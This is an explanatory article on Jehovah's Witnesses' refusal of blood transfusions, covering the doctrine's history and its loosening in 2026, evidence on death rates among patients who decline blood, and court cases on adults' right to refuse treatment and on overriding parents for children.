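# Jehovah's Witnesses, Refused Blood Transfusions and the Exception for Children

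## What do Jehovah's Witnesses refuse, and what changed in 2026?

Jehovah's Witnesses are a Christian denomination that emerged in the United States in the nineteenth century and now reports about 9.2 million members in more than 200 countries and territories. They accept most of modern medicine, but since 1945 their leaders have taught them to refuse blood transfusions, even in an emergency. Surgeons can often operate without transfusing blood, but not always, and some Witnesses have died after refusing blood.

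An adult Witness who understands that she will probably die without blood may refuse it, and her doctors have to respect that. If she refuses blood for her six-year-old, who will also probably die without it, a judge will authorize the transfusion over her objection. *The End of an Absolute* (2026), by the ethics consultants Rafael Escandon and Ian Wolfe in Bioethics Today, traces the American version of this distinction to two cases. In 1965 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled for Bernice Brooks, a Witness whom doctors had transfused against her known wishes after a lower court appointed someone to consent for her. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), a dispute about a girl handing out religious literature, Justice Rutledge wrote that parents "may be free to become martyrs themselves" but are not free to make martyrs of their children.

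Doctors know as much about blood loss when the patient is the mother as when it is her child, and the mother's religious reason for refusing is the same in both cases. Yet the doctors' judgment prevails only for the child. Medical knowledge alone therefore cannot settle who has the last word, which is a problem for the view that the person who knows better should decide.

### From a food law to a medical one

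The doctrine rests on a few Bible verses. In Genesis, God allows Noah and his descendants to eat meat but not the blood in it. In Leviticus, part of the law of Moses, a hunter must pour out the blood of his catch and cover it with dust. In Acts, the leaders of the early church tell non-Jewish converts to "abstain" from several things, including blood.

Witnesses agree with other Christians that many of the Old Testament's food laws have lapsed, but they hold that the ban on blood still applies because it also appears outside those laws. Gerrit Lösch, a member of the Governing Body (the leaders in New York state who set doctrine), called God's words to Noah a "timeless command" in the video transcribed in *Excerpt of Transcript of GB Update #2, 2026 on stored blood*.

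Jews and other Christians have understood the command as a rule about diet, as the Associated Press noted in *Jehovah's Witnesses allow blood-derived products* (2026), a story published by the Jamaica Gleaner. Witnesses interpret the ban on consuming blood as also covering blood that enters the body through a vein, as RE:Online's *moral issues*, a guide for teachers of religion, explains with reference to the scholar George Chryssides. Witness publications have defended this interpretation by arguing that a man whose doctor tells him to abstain from alcohol would hardly be obeying if he had it injected.

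The neurologist Osamu Muramoto, a longtime critic of the doctrine, answered that the analogy fails because alcohol reaches the bloodstream as alcohol whether it is drunk or injected, while eaten blood is digested. Transfused blood keeps circulating and working as blood, so a transfusion is much more like an organ transplant than a meal. Witnesses may accept organ transplants. Their guide for clinicians, *Religious and Ethical Position on Medical Therapy and Related Matters*, states that no biblical command "pointedly forbids" taking in tissue or bone. The January 2024 edition also concedes that the verses about blood are "not stated in medical terms".

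Muramoto's objection looks right as physiology, but it may not undermine the belief, because Witnesses defend the refusal mainly on religious grounds. *Jehovah's Witnesses and blood transfusions*, from the Lutheran church body WELS, quotes and disputes the Witnesses' own answer: "This is a religious issue rather than a medical one". Witness magazines have also emphasized the dangers of transfusion over the years. But a Witness can believe everything the surgeon says about her chances and still refuse, which makes these cases very different from a dispute with someone who thinks the treatment does not work.

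### The rule from 1945 to 2025

*The Watchtower*, the Witnesses' main magazine, published the first prohibition of transfusions on 1 July 1945, according to the timeline in Watchtower Documents' *Doctrinal History*. That September, Witness officials in the Netherlands were still writing in another of the movement's magazines that God had never issued regulations against transfusions. The *Prince* decision, which judges later cited repeatedly in transfusion cases, is older than the doctrine.

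For some years the ban carried no set penalty. The chronology in *the modern historical perspective*, compiled by AJWRB, a reform group critical of the policy, includes a 1958 ruling that a woman who had accepted a transfusion could still take part in the Witnesses' most important annual ceremony because she was merely immature. The *Watchtower* of 15 January 1961 then allowed congregations to expel members who accepted blood and did not repent, and the other members would shun them. In 2000 the leadership told elders, the lay officials who run each congregation, to treat such members as having left of their own accord instead of expelling them, according to the Institute for Religious Research, a critical Christian organization. They were still shunned, which gave members a strong reason to refuse blood besides their own belief.

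As enforcement became stricter, the list of exceptions grew. In 1958 *The Watchtower* left serums such as diphtheria antitoxin and gamma globulin to personal judgment. Witnesses came to call these fractions, meaning smaller products that manufacturers extract from blood, such as albumin, immunoglobulins and clotting factors. By 2000 the rule had taken the form most doctors learned. Witnesses refused whole blood (blood as it leaves the donor) and its four main components (red cells, white cells, platelets and plasma). Each member decided whether to accept fractions.

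The distinction between components and fractions came from the Governing Body, and no Bible verse mentions it. It was not based on how much of the blood each substance makes up. Muramoto pointed out that albumin, which Witnesses could accept, makes up about 2.2 percent of blood by volume, while platelets, which they had to refuse, make up about 0.17 percent.

The rules on a patient's own blood developed separately, and the verse about the hunter mattered most. In 1959 *The Watchtower* reasoned that blood that has left a body must be poured out, so it should not be stored for a later operation. Witnesses could still accept techniques in which blood leaves the body only briefly, including dialysis, the heart-lung machine, and cell salvage, in which the surgical team collects the blood a patient loses and returns it. In 2000 the magazine still held that storing a patient's blood "conflicts with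 God's law".

### March and September 2026

On 20 March 2026 the Governing Body lifted its ban on storing a patient's own blood. Four days later AABB, an association of transfusion specialists, told its members in *Jehovah’s Witnesses to Permit Autologous Blood Transfusion* (2026) that Witnesses could now decide for themselves whether to have their own blood collected, stored and returned. (Autologous means from the patient's own body, as opposed to allogeneic, from another person.) Lösch's stated reason was that the Bible does not comment on what doctors do with a person's own blood. As recently as 2021, official literature had called the practice "not acceptable for Christians", according to AJWRB's *Jehovah’s Witness Blood Policy 2026* (2026).

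The March change helped only some patients. Staff draw the blood between six weeks and five days before an operation, so it can help someone having a planned hip replacement but not someone injured in a car crash. In the Associated Press' *Jehovah’s Witnesses ease policy on transfusions*, the former member Mitch Melin said it would also not help a child who needs repeated transfusions during cancer treatment, and that many Witnesses live in countries where few hospitals could store their blood. Other former members asked why, if the Bible's silence about one's own blood leaves the matter to conscience, its silence about medical transfusion in general does not do the same.

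Six months later the Governing Body accepted most of that argument. Jehovah's Witnesses' press release of 18 September 2026, *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*, is the authoritative text for the present rule. Accepting red cells, white cells, plasma or platelets from another person is now "a matter of personal conscience". Each Witness also decides whether to give blood, as long as the clearly expressed purpose is to supply components or fractions for someone else. Witnesses still refuse whole blood on the basis of Acts 15:20.

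| | Before 20 March 2026 | From 20 March 2026 | Since 18 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole blood from another person | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Main components from another person | Refuse | Refuse | Own conscience |
| Fractions | Own conscience | Own conscience | Own conscience |
| Own blood, stored before an operation | Refuse | Own conscience | Own conscience |
| Own blood, returned during treatment (dialysis, cell salvage) | Own conscience | Own conscience | Own conscience |

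The release does little to explain why whole blood is still forbidden. It says that the Bible does not comment on fractions or on the medical use of one's own blood, and that the same reasoning now extends to the four components. But the early church leaders in Acts did not mention transfusions of whole blood or of red cells, and a patient may now receive all four components, one after another, without breaking the rule. The Witnesses' position seems to be that the command refers to whole blood but not to its separated parts.

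Leaving a matter to conscience is also not the same as recommending it. Paul Gillies, the Witnesses' international spokesman, said in the release that congregations "do not involve themselves" in such decisions. He told the Associated Press, in the story the Jamaica Gleaner carried, that members should not decide lightly and have to pray, study and consider what blood represents in the Bible. Some Witnesses will still refuse everything they refused before. Two Witnesses with the same injury may now choose differently and both remain in good standing, so AJWRB advises doctors to ask each patient about each product and to check whether a signed refusal dates from before the change.

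### How much is left of the ban

In a well-equipped hospital, the Witnesses' prohibition now rules out very little. Blood services separate most donations into components, and doctors give whichever one the patient lacks: red cells for anemia, plasma after some injuries, platelets during some cancer treatments and, more rarely, white cells for certain infections. The atheist writer Hemant Mehta concluded in *Jehovah's Witnesses just gutted their deadly blood transfusion policy* (2026) that the Witnesses had lifted their prohibition on nearly every transfusion that patients typically receive. *Jehovah's Witnesses to allow almost all blood transfusions* (Humanists UK, 2026) reached the same conclusion. Both sources are critical of the doctrine, but their conclusion follows from ordinary hospital practice.

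Doctors still transfuse whole blood in some places, though. Blood services in poorer countries often lack the equipment to separate donations, so doctors there use whole blood. In richer countries, some military and trauma teams carry it for patients who are bleeding to death, because a single bag replaces red cells, plasma and platelets together. A Witness in either place may still have to decide whether to refuse whole blood. Escandon and Wolfe say in Bioethics Today that the change is big but easy to overstate, and the continued use of whole blood is one good reason to agree with them.

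The well-known court cases about Witnesses and blood arose before 18 September 2026, so they no longer describe what Witnesses must refuse. When a judge in one of them wrote that a patient's religion forbade blood, the ban included red cells and platelets, and from 1961 a member who agreed to a transfusion risked losing family and friends. An adult's legal right to refuse does not depend on the religion's rules. OpenAnesthesia's *Management of Patients Who Decline Blood Transfusions* explains to anesthetists that any adult able to make the decision may decline a transfusion, for religious or personal reasons. The change should presumably reduce disputes about children, since parents can now agree to platelets for a child with leukemia without breaking a rule of their faith, but nobody yet knows how many will.

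### The words for what is in dispute

Before treating a patient, doctors must explain the diagnosis, the proposed treatment, its risks and the alternatives, and the patient must agree. Consent would mean nothing if the patient could not refuse, so the doctrine of informed consent also protects informed refusal.

It protects only people who have capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular medical decision. An adult who has capacity is called competent. Capacity depends on the decision, so a feverish patient may be able to decide about a blood test in the morning but not about major surgery that night. Overriding a refusal means lawfully giving the treatment even though the patient, or the patient's parents, have said no. When a court does this for a child, it relies on *parens patriae* (Latin for "parent of the country"), the power of a court or state to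 protect people who cannot protect themselves.

Two more terms, expertise and authority, come from philosophy, and people often confuse them in everyday speech. Expertise means being more reliable than someone else about a given subject. A surgeon has expertise about hemorrhage but, as a surgeon, has none about what God wants. Authority is the power to place another person under a duty by telling them what to do. A police officer directing traffic has authority even over drivers who know the road far better. A judge who orders a child's transfusion has usually learned the medicine that week from the doctors who gave evidence, but the judge's order still binds the parents.

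Deference is the most ambiguous term, because people use it for three different things. The first is believing an expert, as when a Witness accepts her surgeon's estimate that she will probably die without red cells. The second is obeying an expert, which she would be doing if she took the red cells because the surgeon told her to. As a competent adult, she has no legal duty to obey. The third is having to let oneself be overruled, as parents must after a court has ruled against them. They need not believe that the doctors are right, and their consent is not required, but they have to let the transfusion go ahead.

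## How much more likely is death without a transfusion?

When a court overrules a parent who refuses blood for a child, it relies on doctors' evidence that the child may die without a transfusion. That evidence is strong when a patient is bleeding heavily or has already lost most of their red cells. For many planned operations, there is much less evidence that having blood available changes a patient's chance of survival.

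### Why blood loss kills

Oxygen barely dissolves in plasma, the liquid part of blood. Nearly all of it travels on hemoglobin, a protein in the red cells that picks up oxygen in the lungs and releases it in the tissues. Laboratories measure hemoglobin in grams per deciliter (a tenth of a liter) of blood. Doctors call a woman anemic if her hemoglobin is below about 12, and a man if his is below about 13.

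The oxygen that reaches the tissues each minute is roughly proportional to the amount of blood the heart pumps multiplied by the concentration of hemoglobin in it. If hemoglobin halves, the heart has to pump twice as much blood to deliver the same oxygen. *The Limits of Acute Anemia* (Tomić Mahečić, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) explains that the body has some reserve. At rest the tissues take only about a third of the oxygen delivered to them, and thinner blood flows more easily, so the heart can pump more of it. In animal experiments these adjustments fail at a hemoglobin of around 3.

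Fast bleeding can kill before that, because too little fluid remains for the heart to pump. Doctors can replace the fluid with a salt solution, but it carries almost no oxygen and dilutes the remaining red cells. Iron and erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the body produce red cells, take weeks to work. When a patient is losing liters of blood, only red cells can restore her hemoglobin quickly, whether they come from a donor or from her own blood, collected and returned to her.

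### What happened to patients who refused

Researchers cannot ethically withhold blood at random from people with very low hemoglobin, so the best evidence comes from patients who refused it. In *Mortality and morbidity in patients with very low postoperative Hb levels*, Carson, Noveck and colleagues (2002) reviewed the records of 2,083 adults who had surgery between 1981 and 1994 and declined red cells for religious reasons. In 300 of them, hemoglobin fell to 8 or less after the operation. Nobody whose lowest level was between 7.1 and 8.0 died. Among those whose lowest level was between 4.1 and 5.0, 34.4 percent died, but the group was small, so the true figure could be anywhere from 19 to 53 percent.

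*An Update on Mortality and Morbidity in Patients* (Shander, 2014) repeated the analysis with surgical patients treated later, nearly all of them Witnesses. *Severe anemia associated with increased risk of death and myocardial ischemia* (Guinn, Cooter and colleagues, 2018) included people in the hospital for any reason, which may be why more of them died.

| | Patients at 8 g/dL or below | Deaths | Odds of death for each further gram lost |
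|---|---|---|---|
| Carson and colleagues, surgery 1981–1994 | 300 | 0% at 7.1–8.0; 34.4% at 4.1–5.0 | × 2.5 |
| Shander, surgery 2003–2012 | 293 | 8.2% overall | × 1.82 |
| Guinn and colleagues, all admissions 2004–2015 | 263 | 19.8% overall | × 1.55 |

The last column refers to the odds of death, which are easy to confuse with the risk. Odds are the number of patients who die divided by the number who survive. If a third of patients die, the odds are 1 to 2. Multiplying those odds by 2.5 gives 5 to 4, so about 56 percent die. *Approaches to a Patient With Anemia Who Is Refusing a Blood Transfusion*, an article for family doctors, gives the same figure as a 2.5-fold rise in the *risk* of death, which would mean that 83 percent die.

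Everyone in these three groups refused blood, so the numbers show how the danger grows as hemoglobin falls, but not how many patients a transfusion would have saved. Some were so ill they would have died anyway. *Clinical benefits and cost-effectiveness of allogeneic red-blood-cell transfusion* (Beliaev, Marshall and colleagues, 2012) came closer to an answer by matching 103 severely anemic Witnesses with 103 similar patients who accepted red cells. Twenty-one of the Witnesses died, compared with about two of the others. The researchers left out five Witnesses with mild symptoms and a low risk of death, which made refusal look a little more dangerous than it was, but five patients are too few to explain the difference.

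Some patients survive even very low hemoglobin levels. *Management and clinical outcomes for patients with gastrointestinal bleeding who decline transfusion* (2023) covers 30 hospital admissions. Ten patients' hemoglobin fell below 5 g/dL, and nine of them survived. In *What to Do When You Can't Transfuse*, Abib, Hensley and colleagues (2026) describe two people who left Johns Hopkins Hospital alive after falling to 2.1 and 2.8 g/dL, but warn that these are anecdotes about unproven rescue treatments.

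Patients who die after refusing a transfusion often live for days after their hemoglobin reaches its lowest level. *Time course and etiology of death in patients with severe anemia* (Tobian and colleagues, 2009) covers 39 Witnesses who died after surgery with a hemoglobin of 6 or less. Half of them died within two days of reaching their lowest level, but the median was 11 days among those whose lowest level was between 4.1 and 5.0. Many patients who refuse therefore have time to hear the odds again and change their minds.

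### Planned operations

If a Witness comes to her surgeons weeks ahead, they can raise her hemoglobin with iron and erythropoietin, give drugs that reduce bleeding, and wash and return the blood she loses. The hemoglobin level she needs before surgery depends partly on her weight. The Johns Hopkins team calculated that, to finish at a safe level, a patient who will lose a liter of blood should start at a hemoglobin of 9 if she weighs 100 kilograms and 11 if she weighs 50.

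The best-known comparison comes from the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio, where 322 Witnesses had heart surgery between 1983 and 2011. *Outcome of patients who refuse transfusion after cardiac surgery* (Pattakos, Koch and colleagues, 2012) compared them with similar patients who had received blood. After a year, 95 percent of the Witnesses were alive, compared with 89 percent of the transfused patients. After twenty years, the figures were 34 and 32 percent. The Witnesses also had fewer heart attacks and fewer repeat operations for bleeding.

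These results make the Witnesses' outcomes look better than a fair comparison would, because the researchers left out the clinic's other heart patients who had surgery without a transfusion, about 44 percent of them. The Witnesses, some of whom hardly bled at all, were compared only with patients whose doctors had decided to transfuse them. Matching patients on their health before surgery does little to correct for differences in bleeding during it.

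Comparing deaths among patients who did and did not receive transfusions can mislead. In *The WOMAN trial*, which covered women in poorer countries who bled heavily after giving birth, 92 percent of the women who died had received a transfusion, compared with 54 percent of those who lived. The transfusions presumably did not kill them. The women who died had lost an average of 2.1 liters of blood, compared with 1.2 liters for the survivors, so doctors had more reason to transfuse the women who were already more likely to die.

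Surgeons may also turn away Witnesses whose operations look too dangerous without blood in reserve, which leaves a healthier group to study. Other heart studies give mixed results. *Outcomes of cardiac surgery in Jehovah’s Witness patients*, a review, lists one comparison in which 3 percent of 118 Witnesses died, compared with 2 percent of 118 other patients. In a much smaller comparison it lists, three of 16 Witnesses died, compared with two of 48 others. A pooled analysis of ten studies found comparable outcomes with and without transfusion, according to AABB's *Bloodless Cardiac Surgery May Be Feasible Option, Following Appropriate Perioperative Protocols* (2025).

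Kitchens (1993), in *Are transfusions overrated?*, reviewed 16 reports on Witnesses who had operations in which surgeons typically used blood, and estimated that 0.5 to 1.5 percent of the operations ended in death from anemia. The risk is probably lower now at hospitals experienced with such patients. It also depends heavily on the operation. In *Elective surgery without transfusion*, no patient who lost less than half a liter of blood died, whatever their hemoglobin level before surgery.

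### Childbirth and children

Severe bleeding after a birth is hard to predict and can be very fast. *Jehovah’s Witness patients presenting with ruptured ectopic pregnancies* cites an earlier finding that Witnesses who have an obstetric hemorrhage are 44 times as likely to die as other women. Maternal deaths are so rare in rich countries that this ratio is probably based on only a handful of them. That leaves little reason to trust the exact number, but a higher risk of death is consistent with what else is known about rapid blood loss.

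The evidence for children is much weaker, because doctors usually transfuse a child who is in serious danger. Abib and colleagues report that among 196 children at Johns Hopkins whose families declined blood, none died and complications were less common than in other young patients. But the staff told parents from the start that they would transfuse if a child's life or health was threatened, and 6.1 percent of the children, about twelve, received blood. The figures show that good care can avoid most transfusions in children, but not what would have happened to those twelve without blood. Doctors have to infer that from evidence in adults and from physiology.

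### When doctors gave too much blood

For decades doctors transfused most patients whose hemoglobin fell below 10. The rule was based in large part on a 1946 finding that women who had just given birth were physically stronger above that level. That finding doesn't show that transfusions at 9 save lives.

In 1999 a randomized trial in intensive care compared transfusing patients when their hemoglobin fell to about 7 with keeping it above 9. The patients who received less blood did at least as well. Researchers then tested such "restrictive" policies on other kinds of patients. Across 31 trials with more than 12,000 patients, those under the restrictive policy were 43 percent less likely to receive red cells, and about the same share of both groups died within 30 days. Much of the blood doctors had been giving had no measurable benefit. There are exceptions, and the evidence is still limited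 for some patients, including those with heart attacks or brain injuries.

Witnesses had some part in this change. From the 1970s, surgeons who operated on them showed that surgery without transfusion was possible. Medical Xpress' *Study examines outcomes of patients who refuse transfusion following cardiac surgery* (2012) describes a commentary in which the surgeon Victor Ferraris argued that other patients might benefit from the same methods. The trials do not support refusing blood altogether, though, because patients in the restrictive groups could still receive red cells when they fell below the lower threshold.

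Blood was also once far more dangerous than it is today. Before laboratories could test donations for HIV and hepatitis C, contaminated blood and blood products infected more than 30,000 people in the United Kingdom alone, and about 3,000 of them had died by the time a public inquiry reported in 2024. Many people with hemophilia were infected because manufacturers made their clotting factors from the pooled plasma of thousands of donors. A patient who turned down an unnecessary transfusion in 1982 may have made a better choice than her doctor, even if her reason was religious. But the religious rule did not single out the dangerous products, since clotting factors are fractions, which the Witnesses came to leave to each member's conscience. Testing has since made these infections rare in rich countries, so safety is now a much weaker argument for refusing blood.

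### A thousand deaths a year?

Nobody has counted how many Witnesses die each year because of the doctrine. Critics often say about a thousand, a number that comes from AJWRB's *Estimating Mortality* (2017). *Estimating Mortality* gives 1,220 deaths for 2016 and supports that figure with two calculations.

Muramoto, the neurologist who criticized the alcohol analogy, made the first estimate in 2001. In Kitchens' review, refusal of blood caused or contributed to death in 1.4 percent of 1,404 operations, which Muramoto rounded down to 1 percent. About 15 in every 1,000 Americans received a transfusion each year, so he assumed that 15,000 of the country's million Witnesses would need one each year and that 150 of them would die. AJWRB applied the same rate, 0.015 percent of members a year, to 8.1 million Witnesses worldwide.

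Marvin Shilmer, a former Witness official, made the second calculation in 2012, using data on Beliaev's patients in New Zealand. He counted 19 extra deaths over ten years, or 1.9 a year, and divided by the country's 12,700 active Witnesses, which also gives 0.015 percent a year.

The worldwide figure rests on only about 40 deaths, about 20 of them from the 1,404 operations Kitchens studied (1.4 percent), so the agreement between the estimates is weak evidence that it is right. Kitchens had no comparison group, and some of these patients might have died even with a transfusion. His full range of 0.5 to 1.5 percent would give about 600 to 1,800 deaths in 2016. Muramoto's method also assumes that Witnesses everywhere need blood as often as Americans received it, but Americans were receiving more than they needed, and hospitals in many poorer countries had little to give. Shilmer's estimate may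 instead be too low, because he divided the deaths at four hospitals by the number of Witnesses in a whole country.

Hundreds of deaths a year seems plausible under the old rule, and a thousand is possible. AJWRB calls its own figure an extrapolation and says the true number is unknown. Since 18 September 2026, the Witnesses' leaders have let each member decide by conscience whether to accept red cells from a donor, so the number of deaths should fall. How far it falls depends on how many members accept them.

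### The odds and what they are worth

A bleeding patient with a hemoglobin of 4 will probably live if she receives red cells and may well die if she doesn't, and her doctor knows this far better than she does. The doctor's advantage is slight for a routine hip replacement, where a well-prepared Witness who declines blood gives up very little safety.

In both cases, the doctor knows about the patient's chances of survival. No study of hemoglobin could determine whether obeying God is worth a one-in-three chance of death. These two questions are easy to confuse because "you need a transfusion" sounds like a plain medical fact. A doctor who says it means that the patient is more likely to live if she has one, but also assumes that living matters more to her than keeping the command.

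Some refusals rest on a medical mistake. An article in the Watchtower online library uses Kitchens' review to question whether the benefits of transfusion justify the risks. Muramoto's estimate of deaths is based on the same review. A Witness who concludes from such articles that a transfusion of red cells is more likely to kill her than severe anemia is wrong, and her doctor should tell her so.

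## Why may a competent adult refuse blood that would save their life?

A doctor who transfuses a competent adult against her will may owe her damages, even if the doctor was right about every medical fact. In Canada, the United States and other countries whose law descends from England's, lawyers call this wrong battery. It means touching someone on purpose and without consent, in a way that harms them or would offend a reasonable person's dignity. Battery includes operations the patient did not agree to, as well as ordinary assaults such as a punch.

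Justice Robins set out the reasoning in the Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a case about a Witness who reached the hospital unconscious. Except in an emergency, a surgeon who operates without the patient's consent is liable for battery, even if the operation was skillful and helped the patient. Robins quoted the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1914 that any sane adult may decide "what shall be done with his own body".

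A doctor therefore needs the patient's permission to act, even when the doctor is right about the treatment. A builder may be right that a house needs a new roof, and his expertise gives the owner a good reason to agree, but he still can't replace the roof without the owner's consent.

Courts spend little time defending the right to control one's own body. Robins called it fundamental and reasoned from there. The harder legal questions are what can outweigh that right and how to tell what a patient wants when she can't speak.

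### Georgette Malette's card

On 30 June 1979 a car carrying Georgette Malette, 57, hit a truck head-on. The crash killed her husband, the driver, and she reached the hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, unconscious and bleeding heavily. David Shulman, a family doctor on duty in the emergency department, gave her fluids. A nurse then found a card in her purse, written in French. Malette had signed it, but it had no date or witness. In it she identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness, asked to receive no blood "under any circumstances", and listed alternatives she would accept, such as saline solution.

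When Malette's blood pressure dropped, Shulman transfused her himself and took full responsibility. About three hours later her daughter arrived, objected, and signed a document forbidding transfusions, but he continued. Malette recovered well and sued him. The trial judge found that Shulman had treated her competently and that the treatment "may well have been responsible for saving her life". The judge also ordered Shulman to pay her $20,000 for battery, and the appeal judges upheld the award.

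Shulman relied on the emergency exception, which lets a doctor treat an unconscious patient without consent if waiting would endanger her life or health. Robins explained that the exception assumes that a reasonable person would want the help and that the doctor has no reason to think this patient wouldn't. Once Shulman had read Malette's card, he had such a reason and could no longer make that assumption, and he had no other authority to give her blood.

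Shulman also argued that a refusal should count only if a doctor has first explained the risks the patient faces that day. Robins replied that Malette had written the card for exactly the situation where no one could explain the risks to her. That is a good answer about the card's purpose, but it doesn't remove the underlying worry that people sometimes change their minds when death is close. Shulman had wondered whether Malette was still a believer, whether her family had pressed her to sign, and whether she had understood the danger.

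The court replied that doubts have to rest on evidence about the particular patient, and Shulman had none. Anyone could raise the same questions about any card, so if they were enough, no card would bind a doctor. Robins added that if Shulman had had real evidence against the card, he could have treated the patient as he would any other emergency patient. Robins also protected doctors who obey a card. If the patient dies, her relatives can't sue by claiming that the card did not reflect her true wishes.

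### The state's reasons for overriding an adult

Shulman's lawyers argued that two public interests outweighed Malette's refusal: preserving life and protecting the integrity of the medical profession. Robins accepted that the state has a strong interest in preserving life but held that it must generally give way to a competent patient's interest in directing her own life. He added that denying people this choice would lessen the value of life, but someone who believes that life is valuable regardless of what the person living it wants has no reason to accept that. He made a stronger, narrower legal point that no law required patients to accept necessary treatment or stopped doctors from respecting a refusal, while the law of battery made doctors liable for treating patients without consent.

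Robins acknowledged that it is hard for a doctor to stand by. But if a doctor's conscientious judgment could override a refusal, patients would have a right to decide only when they agreed with their doctors.

Governments also have an interest in preventing suicide and in protecting other people. Robins thought neither applied to Malette. She did not want to die, and she accepted every treatment except blood. Her refusal endangered nobody else.

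Danger to others had been the central issue in the Supreme Court of Illinois' *In re Estate of Brooks* (1965). Bernice Brooks was in a Chicago hospital with a peptic ulcer in May 1964. For two years she had told her doctor, Gilbert Demange, that she would not accept blood, and she and her husband had signed a release protecting him and the hospital from liability. The staff assured her that they would stop trying to persuade her. Demange then went to court with government lawyers without telling her or her family. The judge appointed a conservator, a person with legal power to decide for her, who consented to the transfusion.

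The state's lawyers compared the case with compulsory vaccination and bans on polygamy and on handling snakes in church. The Illinois judges answered that courts had upheld those laws because the conduct threatened public health, morals or welfare, which Brooks' refusal did not. Her children were adults, which mattered because other courts had ordered transfusions for a pregnant Witness and for the mother of a young child. The judges wrote that although they might consider her beliefs "unwise, foolish or ridiculous", they could not allow the state to interfere.

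American judges had disagreed about this a few years earlier. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Blood transfusions and medical care against religious beliefs* describes how a New York judge let 69-year-old Jacob Dilgard refuse blood in 1962. Dilgard died, and a year later a federal judge ordered transfusions for Jesse Jones, a 25-year-old mother with a ruptured ulcer.

The courts in *Brooks* and *Malette* reached the same result for different reasons. The Illinois court relied on the constitutional right to practice a religion, which would not help an atheist who was afraid of transfusions. The Ontario court relied on the patient's right over her own body, which does not depend on her reasons for refusing. Since September 2026, this bodily right has been the safer legal basis for Witnesses too, because their religion no longer requires them to refuse red cells and those who still do are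 following their own consciences.

*Brooks* anticipated *Malette* in one respect. The Illinois judges were willing to assume that Brooks was no longer competent when the conservator consented, but her refusal still counted because she had made it repeatedly while competent, knowing that she might die.

### Rosa Pindo Mulla's transfer to Madrid

The most important European decision is *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), a ruling by the seventeen-judge Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights. The Court hears complaints that European governments have violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

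Rosa Pindo Mulla, an Ecuadorian living in the Spanish town of Soria, learned in 2017 that she had a fibroid, a growth in the womb, and doctors advised surgery. On 4 August she signed two documents in front of witnesses. The first was an advance directive, instructions for a time when she could no longer speak for herself. In it she refused whole blood, red cells, white cells, platelets and plasma, even if doctors thought them necessary to save her life. She filed it with the regional register, where the Soria hospital's staff could access it by computer, and the national register also held it. In the second document, a power of attorney that she carried with her, she repeated the refusal and named two friends to represent her.

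In June 2018 she began to bleed badly. Her hemoglobin fell from 12.2 grams per deciliter on 5 June to 4.7 on the morning of 7 June. About a third of the surgical patients studied by Carson and colleagues died at that level. On the night of 6 June a gynecologist at Soria offered her a transfusion. She refused, and they both signed the hospital's consent form recording her refusal. The next day the hospital sent her by ambulance to La Paz, a Madrid hospital about 240 kilometers away known for treating patients without blood. She expected doctors there to block the arteries feeding the fibroid, which would avoid major surgery.

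She was in the ambulance by 12.12 p.m. The doctor traveling with her phoned La Paz to warn that her heart might stop before she arrived. At 12.36 three anesthetists at La Paz faxed the duty judge to ask what they should do. They did not give her name or age. They wrongly stated that she had "verbally expressed her rejection of all types of treatment", when she had refused only blood, and they did not mention that she had refused in writing.

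The judge consulted a forensic doctor, who noted that nobody knew whether the patient was able to consent, and a prosecutor, who saw no reliable evidence of a refusal. At 1.36 p.m. the judge authorized whatever medical or surgical measures were necessary to save her life.

Pindo Mulla arrived within about an hour, with the highest possible score on a standard scale of alertness. Nobody told her about the judge's order or asked for her consent, and she did not know that the surgeons were going to remove her womb. She did not mention her refusal again or show anyone her documents. The operation began soon after 3 p.m. She bled heavily, and the doctors gave her three transfusions of red cells. She learned of them the next day and later described them as "like a rape of my person".

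The Spanish courts rejected her appeals. The provincial court in Madrid reasoned that her advance directive did not apply because it was meant for patients who cannot decide for themselves, and she had been able to decide at the time of the operation. A competent patient had to refuse in writing, and the copy of the consent form that the Soria hospital had given her for the case lacked her signature. The hospital supplied a signed copy in 2020, after her Spanish appeals had failed. The provincial court had not asked why nobody at La Paz had given her a form if she was competent when she arrived.

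### What the Strasbourg judges decided

On 17 September 2024 the Grand Chamber ruled unanimously that Spain had violated Pindo Mulla's right to respect for her private life, read in the light of her freedom of religion. The judges awarded her €12,000 for distress, by nine votes to eight, and €14,000 for legal costs. She had asked for €45,000 for the distress.

The violation lay in how the Spanish authorities reached the decision to treat her. The duty judge lacked essential information about her written refusals, and neither Pindo Mulla nor anyone close to her knew about the doctors' request, so they could not provide that information. Nobody properly examined whether she could still decide for herself. The Spanish appeal courts then failed to correct these mistakes. The Strasbourg judges did not rule that the duty judge should have refused the request, or question the doctors' view that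 she needed urgent surgery to survive.

The Court affirmed that a competent adult may refuse treatment even if she will die without it. But the right to private life has limits, and when a patient's life is in immediate danger, the state also has a duty to protect it. That duty prevails if doctors or judges make reasonable efforts to establish whether she really refuses treatment and still can't. The Court named no other ground for treating an adult like Pindo Mulla against her will, so a clearly valid refusal should presumably stand.

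Two of the judges, Ktistakis and Mourou-Vikström, wanted the Court to say so more plainly and called its approach "rather paternalistic". The eight who opposed the €12,000 award emphasized that the violation was "essentially procedural". They feared that emergency doctors would hesitate if every transfusion that later proved unwanted counted as a human rights violation, and they pointed out that this one had saved Pindo Mulla's life. Lesseliers (2024), in *Pindo Mulla v. Spain*, a commentary on the blog Strasbourg Observers, asks whether fair procedure is enough to protect a patient's autonomy. In this case it might have been, because the order would have been very hard to justify if someone had sent the judge the signed form or asked Pindo Mulla.

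In earlier cases, judges had wrongly overridden patients' refusals without a fair hearing. Nobody told Brooks about the hearing at which a court overrode hers. In New York, a judge authorized transfusions without a full hearing for Denise Nicoleau, who had bled heavily after giving birth. The state's highest court ruled in January 1990 that the hospital should have respected her refusal, according to the Center for Practical Bioethics' *The Case of Jehovah's Witness*.

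### What makes a refusal binding

The Strasbourg judges listed what doctors must be able to establish when a patient refuses life-saving treatment in an emergency:

- She had capacity when she made the decision.
- She understood what refusing would mean, including the risk of death.
- She decided freely. (In *Re T*, English judges set aside a refusal partly because they thought the patient's mother had influenced it too strongly.)
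- The medical staff know about the refusal.
- It is clear and specific, and it applies to the situation she is now in.
- It is still her position.

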